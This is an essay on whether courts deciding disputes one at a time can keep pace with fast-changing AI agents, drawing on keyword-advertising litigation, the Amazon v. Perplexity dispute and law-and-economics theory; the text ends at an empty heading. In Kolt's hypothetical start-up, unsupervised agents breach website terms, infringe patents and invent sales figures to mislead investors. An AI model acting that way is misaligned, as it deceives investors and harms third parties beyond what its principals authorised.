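# Can case-by-case adjudication keep pace with fast-changing AI agents?

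## Courts, advance rules, regulatory sandboxes and AI agents: the basics

In case-by-case adjudication, courts make law by deciding individual disputes after the conduct has taken place. Much of English and American law developed this way. Someone who had suffered a loss sued, a judge decided who should bear it and gave reasons, and later judges followed those reasons in similar cases. The method is slow because courts act only once someone sues, and a decision may take years. The delay matters little in a dispute over a boundary wall, which changes little in the meantime, but it may matter a good deal for AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by acting on other software, for example to browse, buy things or run code. Developers replace the models inside them several times a year, which changes how the agents behave.

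Litigation over agents has only just begun, so most of the evidence on how courts cope with fast-changing technology comes from older disputes. One of the best documented concerns keyword advertising, in which a business pays a search engine to show its advertisement when a user types a chosen word, which may be another firm's trade mark. Courts in Europe and the United States took years to decide whether a business may buy a rival's name as a keyword. How far that experience applies to agents depends partly on what courts produce, and at which stage of a case.

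### How a decision becomes precedent

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or usually do follow. Most decisions never become precedents because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, the parties in most cases agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. A decision sets a precedent when the court has to resolve a disagreement about the law itself. Only the holding, which is the ruling on the disputed legal point, binds later courts, not passing remarks elsewhere in the judgment.

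Judges seldom state a holding in one clear sentence, so later courts have to work out how widely to read it. The textbook example dates from 1932, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a maker of ginger beer could be liable to a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. She had no contract with him. The precedent might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if it is made carelessly. All three readings fit the facts. The widest covers products nobody had thought of in 1932, and courts apply old case law to new machines largely through this kind of reading.

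A later court can also "distinguish" a precedent, which means declining to follow a ruling that seems to apply because the facts differ. For example, a court may have ruled that a person who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court may let another recipient keep such property because she had already pledged it as security for a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new, narrower ruling must still be consistent with the result of the old case. Distinguishing lets the law adapt without overruling precedents. But when a product changes every few months, every release gives the losing side a new difference to argue about.

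How far a precedent reaches depends on the rank of the court that set it. The American federal system has 94 district courts that try cases, appeals courts in thirteen circuits above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. A district judge's ruling settles the dispute between the parties, but Mead (2012), in *Stare Decisis in the Inferior Courts of the United States*, found that other judges routinely give it little or no deference, even within the same district. A published decision by a three-judge appeals panel binds later panels in that circuit and the district courts below. Other circuits need not follow it, so two parts of the country can have opposite answers to the same legal question until one circuit changes its position or the Supreme Court resolves the conflict.

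### Injunctions, early motions and appeals

Disputes over a new technology often first reach a judge as a request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct while the case is still going on. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recited this test in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a dispute over a shopping agent. It added that serious questions about the merits can be enough if the hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff and the remaining conditions hold. Either way, the judge has to predict from early and often thin evidence, and the case may end differently.

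Another early ruling comes on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the law would give the plaintiff no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff has won only the right to go on and offer evidence. A field can therefore have many rulings but little settled law. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Trademarks as Keywords to Trigger Internet Search Engine Advertisements*, a survey from March 2010, found that most American opinions on keyword advertising dealt with pre-trial motions and that very few cases had reached a final ruling.

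On appeal, a higher court reviews the lower court's decision rather than retrying the case. When the appeal concerns a preliminary injunction, the appeals judges ask whether the district judge chose the right legal rule, and then whether she applied it in a way that was illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record, which is the evidence the parties filed in the lower court. An appeals court therefore rules on a product as it stood when the parties filed that evidence, even if the developer has since released a new version. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged this limit and confined its opinion to the technology "as presented in the filings".

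### How the CJEU differs

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives binding interpretations of EU law. In the cases that matter here, a national court tries the dispute. If the outcome depends on what an EU rule means, the national court can pause the case and send the CJEU a question, which is called a preliminary reference. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must send the question unless it is irrelevant to the dispute, the CJEU has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The CJEU restated these three exceptions in *Remling* (2026).

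*Remling* also shows the steps in a reference and how long they can take. The Dutch authorities refused a Moroccan man a residence permit in October 2019. He lost in the district court in March 2021 and appealed to the Council of State. On 13 December 2023, the Council of State asked the CJEU whether it could decline to make a reference without explaining which exception applied. The CJEU held a hearing in March 2025 and heard an Advocate General, an adviser who proposes an answer, in June 2025. On 24 March 2026, it ruled that the Council of State could not. The reference alone took more than 27 months, and the Dutch court still had to decide on the permit. This is a single immigration case, so it doesn't show how long references take on average.

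A common-law court, such as an American appeals court, decides a dispute between two parties, and its ruling on the law binds the courts below it. The CJEU interprets the rule and leaves the national court to apply it. According to the European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure*, EU law has no doctrine of binding precedent, so the CJEU's answer formally binds only the court that asked and any others handling the same case. In practice the difference is smaller. The legal scholar Gar Yein Ng argues that the CJEU has a de facto system of precedent because it gives weight to its earlier judgments. It almost never overturns one, while other supreme courts do so more often, according to *How the Court's Path Dependence Affects Its Role as a Relational Actor*. Europe thus tends to get a single answer where the United States may have several at once, but an outdated European answer is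 harder to overturn in court.

### Keyword advertising and the statutes behind it

Suppose a shopper types "Nike" into Google. The ordinary results, ordered by relevance, lead mostly to Nike's shoes and clothing. A short advertisement for Reebok appears beside or above them, under a heading such as "sponsored links", because Reebok chose "Nike" as a keyword. Reebok pays Google each time somebody clicks on the advertisement, which does not have to contain the word "Nike". If several advertisers choose the same keyword, Google orders their advertisements by the price each will pay per click, past clicks and its own assessment of each advertisement's quality.

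Nike would complain that Reebok is profiting from its name. Reebok would reply that it is offering an alternative to someone who is plainly shopping for shoes. Trade mark legislation already governed the matter in both the United States and Europe, so judges did not have to settle it from first principles. The American statute, the Lanham Act of 1946, covers a "use in commerce" of a mark that is likely to cause confusion. This is the main American test for infringement, and it asks whether consumers would probably mistake who is responsible for the goods. The European directive of 1988 let an owner stop others from "using in the course of trade" a sign identical to its mark for identical goods. Its examples included putting the sign on packaging and using it in advertising.

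None of those words covers a search term that the shopper types but the advertisement never shows. The American statute contained two possible definitions of "use in commerce", and courts disagreed over which applied. In Europe, the CJEU treated the list of examples as open in *Google France and Google* (2010), partly because legislators had drawn it up before electronic commerce fully emerged.

In the keyword cases, then, judges were developing broad statutory words, whereas in pure common law, such as the ginger-beer case, they supplied the governing principle themselves. The keyword cases are therefore a fairly close match for disputes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking statute from the 1980s, where judges have to decide what it means for someone to "access" a computer when software does the clicking. They are a looser match for negligence claims by people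 whom an agent has harmed, because courts make more of that law themselves.

### What a court needs to know about an agent

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, stress that an agent plans and adapts over many actions while people check on it only occasionally. The shopping agent in the Amazon dispute is an example. A user of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, tells the built-in agent to find an item on Amazon. The agent takes a screenshot of the browser window on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser carries them out, and Amazon's servers deliver the next page.

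A court faced with this has to determine who directs the agent. The user sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers supply the individual steps, so either the user or Perplexity could be the one "acting" in a legal sense. The court also has to determine what each of the three sets of computers involved does. Perplexity's computers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The user can't see this, but it may be decisive under a statute about access to computers.

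If something goes wrong, the court will ask who could have prevented the harm. The user could have given narrower instructions or checked the order before paying. The developer could have built in a spending limit, or made the agent identify itself to the websites it visits. The website could have blocked the agent, but only if it could tell the agent from a human customer. The developer holds much of the evidence on these points, and a software update can change all of it.

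### Advance rules and regulatory sandboxes

Advance rules, which lawyers also call ex ante rules, are duties that a legislature or regulator sets before harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or licensing. The EU's AI Act is the most prominent example. It bans some uses of AI, sorts others by risk, and requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale. Advance rules also face delays. The Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act was drafted before agents were in wide use.

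In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms try a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. A bank might let an AI agent make real payments for a few hundred volunteers while the regulator watches and the bank promises to cover any losses. The regulator learns how the product behaves before writing or enforcing a general rule, and the firm gets a limited trial with less legal risk.

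Engineers also use the word "sandbox" for a closed computer system, more clearly called an isolated test environment, in which they run a model so that its actions cannot reach the outside world. A developer can set one up without telling any authority, and it may contain no real customers. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement whose participants usually deal with real customers. A report that an agent has escaped from a "sandbox" is thus about a failed technical barrier and has no bearing on whether regulatory sandboxes work.

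### Four measures of keeping pace

A court system can keep pace in one sense and fall behind in another, so it helps to split the question.

The time to a first ruling is the time until any judge decides the disputed legal point. Requests for preliminary injunctions can shorten this, sometimes to a few months. A first ruling shows the industry how one judge views the point, but a ruling from an American district court binds hardly anyone beyond the parties.

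The time to a first binding appellate ruling is usually longer and is a more useful measure for firms. In the United States, that ruling is a published decision by a circuit panel, which binds only that circuit. The nearest European equivalent is the CJEU's answer to a preliminary reference, because of the weight its judgments carry in practice.

The time to settled doctrine ends when appeal courts stop giving conflicting answers and new cases follow a known test. Dating that point takes some judgement, because parts of a field can settle at different times. The Congressional Research Service reported in a 2010 survey that the conflict over "use in commerce" in trademark law had ended, but that courts still disagreed about confusion, so it was unclear whether keyword advertising was lawful.

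All three durations depend on the starting date. Counting from the filing of a lawsuit measures how fast the courts work, while counting from the product's launch also includes the time before anyone sued, which people affected by the product have to wait through too.

The remaining measure is whether the answer still fits the technology when it arrives. For a court ruling, this depends on whether the facts that decided the case are still true of the products on sale that day. Suppose a court rules for a developer because its agent works through a browser on the user's own computer. If the developer later moves the browser to its own data centre, that fact is no longer true, though the user may not notice any change. A ruling based on who could have prevented the loss would still apply after the move, but it would be less useful to a firm trying to predict its liability, since each new case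 would need fresh evidence on that question.

Findings about how reliably an agent behaves may go out of date even faster. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. A judge who had seen only the later office results would have thought the system far more dependable than it proved at the newspaper.

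## What legal theory predicts about the speed of case law

If the facts behind a ruling may go out of date within a year or two, it matters how much the ruling cost and how many disputes it resolved in the meantime. Legal theorists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Most of them asked which way of making law gives better results for the money and treated speed as only one factor, so their arguments need some adapting.

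### Rules, standards and the number of disputes

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) sorts laws by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the driver can know the limit before setting out. A ban on driving "at an excessive speed" is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what counted as excessive. A rule takes more work to make, since someone has to study roads, cars and accidents before choosing the number. A standard takes more work each time it comes up, because the driver has to guess what is allowed, a lawyer has to advise, and the judge has to do the study that the legislature did not.

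Whether a rule costs less overall than case-by-case adjudication depends mainly on how often the question arises. The rule breaks even when the total saved across disputes equals the extra cost of making it. In a hypothetical example, a rule on when a shopping agent must identify itself costs an extra $10 million in studies, consultation and drafting, and saves $50,000 in legal fees and court time per dispute. It breaks even after 200 disputes. That requires 20 disputes a year if the rule lasts ten years, 100 a year if technology outdates it in two years, and 400 a year if technology outdates it in six months.

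Counting only disputes understates the rule's value, because people who never go to court also have to work out what the law requires. If 2,000 businesses each save $5,000 in legal advice, those savings cover the cost of the rule before anyone sues.

Precedent blurs the contrast between rules and standards, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) devotes a section to it. Once an appeals court has held that an AI agent must identify itself, the standard works much like a rule for every court below, and the litigants have paid much of the cost of making it. But a precedent goes out of date just as a regulation does, and the years spent waiting for it shorten its useful life. Suppose the technical fact behind a ruling stays true for five years after the first lawsuit, and a binding appeal decision takes three, so the ruling is useful for two years. If the fact stays true for only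 two years, the parties have paid for a rule that is out of date before the court issues it.

Legislatures also take time to make law, which leaves less time before the technology changes, as the slow passage of the EU's AI Act showed. Fast product cycles therefore favour laws general enough to still apply after an update, without favouring either courts or legislatures as the source of those laws. However, general laws take more work to apply to each case.

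Rules can also be detailed. Kaplow pointed out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. A regulator can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at one fact. The common complaint that advance rules are too blunt for AI agents is often about how detailed the rules are, not about when they are written.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

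Kaplow's sum treats a dispute as a cost, but lawsuits can also prevent harm. Even before a judge rules, a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether society should rely on the threat of lawsuits or on direct regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

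Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than the authorities do. AI developers usually know more about their agents than a regulator does, and they learn of changes first. A business that uses an agent knows its own customers and accounts, but it may know very little about how the underlying model fails. In a companion paper, Shavell allowed for cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the injurers don't. A regulator that collected incident reports from hundreds of firms could have that advantage over a shop that has just installed an agent, but it would be unlikely to have it over the agent's developer.

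Users often can't pay a court judgment. A large developer can pay most of them, though its agents could conceivably cause losses beyond its means. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder replaces staff with AI agents. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors, all without human oversight. The agents may breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors. They aren't legal persons, so nobody can sue them, and Kolt notes that holding the founder liable is difficult too. Even a plaintiff who succeeded might find that the company has only a few thousand dollars.

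How likely a victim is to sue depends on whether they notice the loss, can trace it and think it worth pursuing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the injurer who never reaches court the "disappearing defendant", as distinct from the "judgment proof" one who gets there and can't pay. AI agents could produce many disappearing defendants. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that today's identity protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own registration system, and tracing is easier than they suggest when one company hosts the agent and keeps its logs. It is much harder when agents from several firms act on each other's messages. Small losses are also unlikely to reach court, because someone whose agent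 overpays by $3 won't hire a lawyer, even if a million others have lost the same amount.

Shavell counts lawyers, the litigants' own time and the courts as the running costs of litigation. These costs arise mostly after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to inspect the careful and the careless alike. For that reason *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter, favours tort suits for very improbable accidents. It favours regulation where the injurers are too poor to pay. AI agents can cause both one-off failures, which suit the courts, and faults that recur in millions of transactions, for which litigation would be the more expensive option.

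For AI agents, the four conditions together favour liability fairly strongly when a rich company has harmed another company that can see the damage, but they favour regulation when poor or untraceable users cause scattered losses.

#### The size of the gap

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put numbers on the weakness of the threat. Let x be the money spent on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

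x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of harm and assets, since a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose an agent could cause $10 million of harm, its operator has $2 million, and half of victims would sue. The operator will behave as if the harm were $1 million. The effect on safety depends on how well precautions work. If the chance of an accident is 1/(2(1 + x)), where x is spending on precautions in thousands of dollars, the operator ought to spend about $70,000 but will spend about $21,000, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.7% to 2.2%.

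In the model, regulation fails for a different reason. The regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard based on the average risk. If one firm's agent could do $1 million of harm by mishandling a calendar and another's could do $9 million by mishandling payments, both must take precautions suited to $5 million of harm. The calendar firm then spends too much on precautions and the payments firm too little. A uniform standard performs worse the more firms differ. This counts in favour of liability for AI agents, because businesses use the same AI model for such different tasks.

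Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would if it were acting alone, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and injurers can always pay. If either is too unlikely, the threat adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

#### Deterrence before the law settles

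All of this assumes that a firm knows it will have to pay if someone sues. In a new field it doesn't know that, and the uncertainty can last for years. Defenders of case law can reply that an uncertain threat also deters. Suppose an accident would cause $10 million of harm, which the firm has the money to cover. The firm thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would hold it liable, and expects that it would pay five years after the accident. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its expected liability for an accident is about $2.5 million. That is a quarter of the true harm, but it still justifies spending $100,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points, because the safeguard reduces expected liability by about $125,000.

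The reply is a good one, and it means that slow doctrine does not have to mean slow deterrence, but it has limits. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that vagueness about the required level of care can make firms too careful or not careful enough. Firms take too much care when a little more sharply reduces their chance of losing in court, and too little when the outcome looks so random that care barely helps.

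The reply also works only where taking more care reduces the firm's legal risk. A developer worried about mistaken purchases can add a spending limit without waiting for an appeals court. But when the dispute is over whether an agent may enter a website at all, as in Amazon's case against Perplexity, taking more care does not make a forbidden visit permissible. The developer has to risk losing in court or withdraw the product, and a cautious developer may withdraw something that a court would later have allowed. The time to a binding ruling therefore matters a great deal for questions of permission. Legislators could shorten the wait by settling some of these questions themselves, and several current bills would specify who is liable for an agent's actions.

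### How litigation might improve the law

The value of waiting for the courts also depends on whether their later answers are better than their early ones. In 1977 two American scholars gave reasons to think they are, neither of which depends on judges being wise.

Paul Rubin argued in *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* that the common law becomes efficient because people fight inefficient rules harder than efficient ones. Suppose a rule makes websites bear the losses from badly behaved agents. This costs the websites $9 million a year, while developers could prevent the same losses for $2 million. The websites would gain more from a new rule than the developers would lose, so they keep suing and can outspend the developers. Once a court shifts the burden to developers, the developers have too little to gain from the old rule to keep fighting for it. This works only if both sides expect to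 face the question again. When only one side does, Rubin concluded, the law drifts towards that side whether or not the result is efficient.

In *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, George Priest argues that the law can improve even if the parties don't care about the future and judges don't intend to improve it. Bad rules cause more waste and accidents, so they produce bigger disputes, which more often end up in court. Suppose there are 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, litigants challenge half of the bad rules and a fifth of the good ones, and judges decide by tossing a coin. Twenty-five bad rules become good and ten good ones become bad, which leaves 115 good rules. If this continues, the share of good rules levels off at about 71%, so some bad rules always remain.

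Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave judges a larger role in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007). The judges in their model have biases and can escape a precedent only by distinguishing it, which takes effort and requires making a new fact relevant. For example, if the rule at first depended only on whether the user had authorised a purchase, a judge who found it too favourable to developers might make it also depend on whether the agent had identified itself. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that the biases tend to cancel out over many cases while the law becomes more precise, so change is beneficial on average. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer later used American appeal decisions to test whether the law converges in this way.

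These models predict very little about how long improvement takes, which is the main question for agents. Suppose each appeal has a 10% chance of replacing a bad rule, and two appeals a year raise the point. On average, the correction takes ten appeals, or five years. If the rule concerns a feature that developers will drop after two years, the chance of correcting it in time is about 34%. The models also assume that the same facts stay relevant. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, judges add relevant facts one at a time to a lasting body of law, but with agents, a developer can make a fact irrelevant by releasing an update.

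Settlement is another obstacle, because a settled dispute produces no precedent. Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that people settle the clear cases and take the close ones to trial. The cases that judges see are therefore a poor sample of all disputes. Marc Galanter had already described in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how frequent litigants shape precedent by settling cases that might produce an unfavorable ruling and fighting those that might produce a favorable one.

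A developer's incentive to settle before a court rules can be very strong. Suppose a customer claims $100,000, and the developer sees a 30% chance of a precedent that would cost it $20 million in later cases. Avoiding that ruling is worth up to $6 million to the developer, and the customer will probably accept $150,000. The customer gains from settling, but the next customer has to start again without a precedent. A rival company that wants a ruling is harder to persuade to settle. Commercial disputes over access could therefore produce case law sooner than injuries to individuals do, even if the injuries are more common.

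### One dispute at a time

Even a case that reaches judgment may be a poor basis for a general rule. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, published posthumously in 1978, gives one reason. Fuller saw the essence of adjudication as allowing the people affected by a decision to present evidence and reasoned argument. This becomes unworkable when a decision affects too many people in too many ways. Fuller compared such a "polycentric" problem to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. His examples included a court trying to set wages and prices across an economy.

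Access to websites is partly this kind of problem. A ruling that shopping agents may enter any site a customer can enter would affect Amazon and Perplexity, but also publishers that depend on advertising that agents never look at, small shops that can't afford the extra traffic, and blind customers who use agents to get through badly designed pages. Most of those affected would not be parties to the case. Outsiders can sometimes file a brief, but they can't call witnesses or settle.

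Fuller thought nearly all disputes had some polycentric element, so whether courts should take a case depended on how much. He also thought courts could handle a good deal of it if later judges read precedents flexibly and revised them as unforeseen effects appeared. For AI agents this is a serious qualification, because it makes the number of later cases crucial, and later cases take time. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, American courts dealing with toxic substances, defective products and medical malpractice turned themselves into small regulatory agencies. That may solve Fuller's problem, but it loses much of what was supposed to distinguish courts from regulators.

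Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) draws on psychological research showing that people overestimate how common something is when they have a vivid example in front of them. The case a judge is deciding can have this effect on the rule the judge makes. Suppose the first important case about an office agent concerns one that deleted a hospital's records. The judge might well require human approval before an agent changes any file. That rule would make sense for hospital records but would be unreasonable for the millions of agents that do things like rename holiday photographs.

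Schauer's argument matters for speed because the earliest rulings rest on the fewest examples. A court that rules within months gives the industry guidance sooner, but it has seen only one agent, and probably an unusual one, since ordinary agents seldom cause lawsuits. Waiting for ten cases would give the court a fairer picture, but the agents in those cases may no longer be on sale. His argument doesn't automatically favor legislatures, because legislators also react to vivid cases and don't have to hear from the other side first.

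### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, because that was the harm visible at the time.

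Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear the technology is hard to change. The first problem limits rules written in advance, and the second limits courts. A judge knows the harm is real because somebody has suffered it, but by then the product has spread. How much this delay matters depends on what is hard to reverse. A developer can update every copy of an agent in a day, but the arrangements around the agent are harder to change. Once a company has dismissed its purchasing department, for example, obeying an order to switch off its purchasing agent becomes very costly. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct later, which for agents might mean keeping a manual way of doing the job.

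Gary Marchant, an American law professor, made the stronger claim that the gap is growing. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he gave two causes of what he and others call the "pacing problem". Many laws assume that technology stays the same, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them have become slower. The claim is easy to believe about AI, but law that is older than a technology can still protect people if it already leads to sensible results.

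*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and that judges should make most of it by applying long-standing principles case by case. Fraud, for example, is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses. Dickinson finds the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in responses to technologies from the printing press to elevators and ChatGPT. A tracker he cites lists more than 150 federal bills on AI from a single two-year Congress.

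Dickinson objects to special AI laws mostly because of who writes them and what those people can know. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going before even its developers know. The largest companies have the strongest incentive to influence the result, and the rules may lock in early designs or keep out new competitors. Agencies then find the rules hard to revise, because American rule-making has accumulated so many procedural steps that officials avoid it, a problem lawyers call "ossification". Dickinson can therefore answer Marchant that rules tailored to a technology can leave the law less adaptable than before.

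Dickinson's case for general principles is persuasive for part of the field. If Kolt's third agent invents sales figures to impress investors, a court can recognise a misrepresentation without an AI statute, though it would still have to decide whether the founder is responsible for it. The argument is less persuasive on access to websites. Existing American law in that area includes the CFAA, a technology-specific statute that Dickinson uses as a case study in the dangers of such laws, so courts have to apply his general principles through the kind of text he warns against.

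Large firms lobby legislators, but Galanter's frequent litigants also shape case law by choosing which disputes reach judgment. Dickinson's argument is also more about the quality of general law than about how soon anyone can rely on it. A firm may wait six years to learn how a sound principle applies.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

Several of these theories lead to different expectations about what happens when a new technology reaches the courts.

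If Kaplow's analysis of precedent holds, the first appellate rulings should make later disputes fewer and cheaper. Lawyers should stop arguing about the legal test and argue only about whether the facts meet it. If technology changes too fast, courts should face the same legal question again with each new version of the product. Keyword advertising is a fairly easy test of this, because the basic practice of selling keywords to advertisers lasted for years. If case law struggled there, that would be a bad sign for agents, but success would be weaker evidence that it can keep pace with them.

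Rubin and Galanter would expect the law to come mainly from disputes between companies that both care about the precedent. Shavell's conditions similarly favor suits by plaintiffs with large, traceable losses against defendants who can pay. Suits by individuals with small or scattered losses should be rare and often settle. A steady flow of final judgments in such suits would be evidence against all three theories.

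Gennaioli and Shleifer's model implies that courts will refine their tests by adding relevant facts and that the distortions from individual judges' biases will shrink over many cases. Lasting splits between appeals courts, or tests that grow longer without making outcomes easier to predict, would be evidence against it. Schauer's argument implies that early rulings will rest on mistaken beliefs about ordinary behaviour. In keyword advertising, researchers can check whether shoppers were as confused as judges supposed.

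Marchant and Dickinson disagree most clearly about old laws. If Dickinson is right, courts should reach workable answers under broad, long-standing principles, and laws written for a particular technology should age badly. If Marchant is right, those broad principles should leave important questions open for longer than a product stays on the market. Both could be partly right, with general law working well for fraud and carelessness but badly for deciding who may access a computer system.

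## Keyword advertising in the European courts

Europe's keyword cases are a fair test of the disagreement between Marchant and Dickinson, because the trade mark directive was a broad law that predated search engines. In an early dispute, a German court ruled against the search engine Excite in 2000 for linking keywords to banner advertisements, according to ClickZ's *Google's French Fracas*, though the parties later settled. The cases that produced an answer for the whole EU began in France in 2003.

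### Three French lawsuits

Viaticum, a travel business, owned the trademarks "Bourse des Vols" and "Bourse des Voyages" (roughly, "flight exchange" and "travel exchange"). People who typed them into Google saw advertisements for Viaticum's competitors. On 13 October 2003 the regional court in Nanterre held that Google had infringed the marks and ordered it to pay compensation.

Within days, as ClickZ reported, news emerged that Louis Vuitton had also sued Google. Its complaint was more serious because searches for its name brought up sellers of imitation bags, and Google let advertisers combine the name with words such as "copy". The regional court in Paris ruled for Vuitton on 4 February 2005. In the third case, CNRRH, a matrimonial agency trading under the mark "Eurochallenges", sued Google and the operators of two rival sites. It won in Nanterre on 14 December 2004.

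Google then lost all three appeals, in March 2005, March 2006 and June 2006. In the Viaticum case, the Versailles appeal court called Google an accessory to infringement but upheld the order against it. By the summer of 2006 six French rulings had gone against Google, and a lawyer advising a search engine in Paris could reasonably have treated the point as settled.

Google took the cases to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil disputes. On 20 May 2008 it put all three on hold and referred questions to the CJEU, which heard argument in March 2009 and answered on 23 March 2010, 22 months after the referral. In the Viaticum case, 38 months had already passed between the Versailles ruling and the referral, so reaching the referral took longer than getting the CJEU's answer.

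The CJEU rejected the French view that a search engine infringes a trade mark by selling it as a keyword, but by then French courts had been holding Google liable on that view for nearly six and a half years. The delay also affected other firms. Until 2010, Google blocked a keyword in most of the EU if the mark's owner objected, and it lifted the block only after the CJEU had ruled. While the question was undecided, advertisers who could lawfully have used a blocked keyword to offer shoppers an alternative were unable to do so.

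### How the CJEU reasoned

The directive protects a trademark against the use of an identical sign only if that use is in the course of trade, relates to goods or services, and could harm one of the mark's functions.

The CJEU considered the advertiser first. It held that a rival agency that chooses "Eurochallenges" as a keyword uses the mark in the course of trade, because it does so to display its own advertisement for profit. The agency also uses the mark in relation to its own services, even if the advertisement never shows the word, because it wants people searching for its competitor to consider those services.

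Google, like its advertisers, acts commercially when it stores the keyword, displays the advertisement and collects the money. The CJEU nonetheless held that Google does not "use" the trade mark, because using a mark means, at least, using it in one's own commercial communication. Google only creates the technical conditions for its customers to do that, and being paid for the service makes no difference. The distinction is easy to apply and directed trade mark claims towards advertisers. It also depends on the assumption that a search engine's advertisements carry only other people's messages, which is less obviously true of some of the businesses that came later.

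The CJEU then considered how an advertisement might harm a mark's essential function, which is to show buyers where goods come from. An advertisement harms that function if a normally informed and reasonably attentive internet user can't tell, or can tell only with difficulty, whether the goods come from the mark's owner, a firm linked to the owner, or somebody else. An advertisement fails this test if it suggests a link to the owner or is too vague about where the goods come from. In a search for "Nike", an advertisement headed "Reebok running shoes" would probably pass, but one headed "Official trainers, low prices", with an unfamiliar web address, might not.

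Owners may also have to outbid rivals to advertise under their own names. The CJEU accepted that this affects them, but found no harm to the mark's advertising function, because the owner's site would still appear in the ordinary results, free of charge and usually near the top. This reasoning depends on the layout of Google's page, so a redesign could undermine it. On a phone, two or three advertisements can push the free results off the screen.

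Google could still be liable under other national laws, so the last question was whether it could rely on the hosting exemption in the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000. The exemption protects a firm that stores information for a customer, provided the firm acts quickly to remove the information once it learns that it is unlawful. The CJEU held that this covers a search engine whose role is "merely technical, automatic and passive". Charging money and matching keywords to searches did not disqualify Google. Its role in writing the advertisements or choosing the keywords could count against it, and the CJEU left the French courts to determine what that role had been.

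On 13 July 2010, in *Société Google France c/ Société Louis Vuitton Malletier*, the Cour de cassation annulled the entire Paris appeal ruling and sent the case back to a differently composed panel. The Paris judges had refused Google the exemption because it organised the drafting of advertisements, decided where they appeared, supplied a tool for choosing keywords and encouraged advertisers to bid more. The Cour de cassation held that these reasons were not an adequate legal basis for the refusal. It also faulted the judges for ruling on Google's foreign sites without asking whether the advertisements there were aimed at the French public.

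Both sides claimed victory. Google (2010) wrote that the rulings left "no doubt that there was no trade mark infringement". LVMH, Vuitton's parent company, welcomed the same decision in *The French Supreme Court requires the Paris Court of Appeals to rule* because the Paris court could still find Google liable under general civil law. Google was right about trade mark infringement, but the hosting question was open again, more than seven years after Vuitton first noticed the advertisements.

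### Filling in the test

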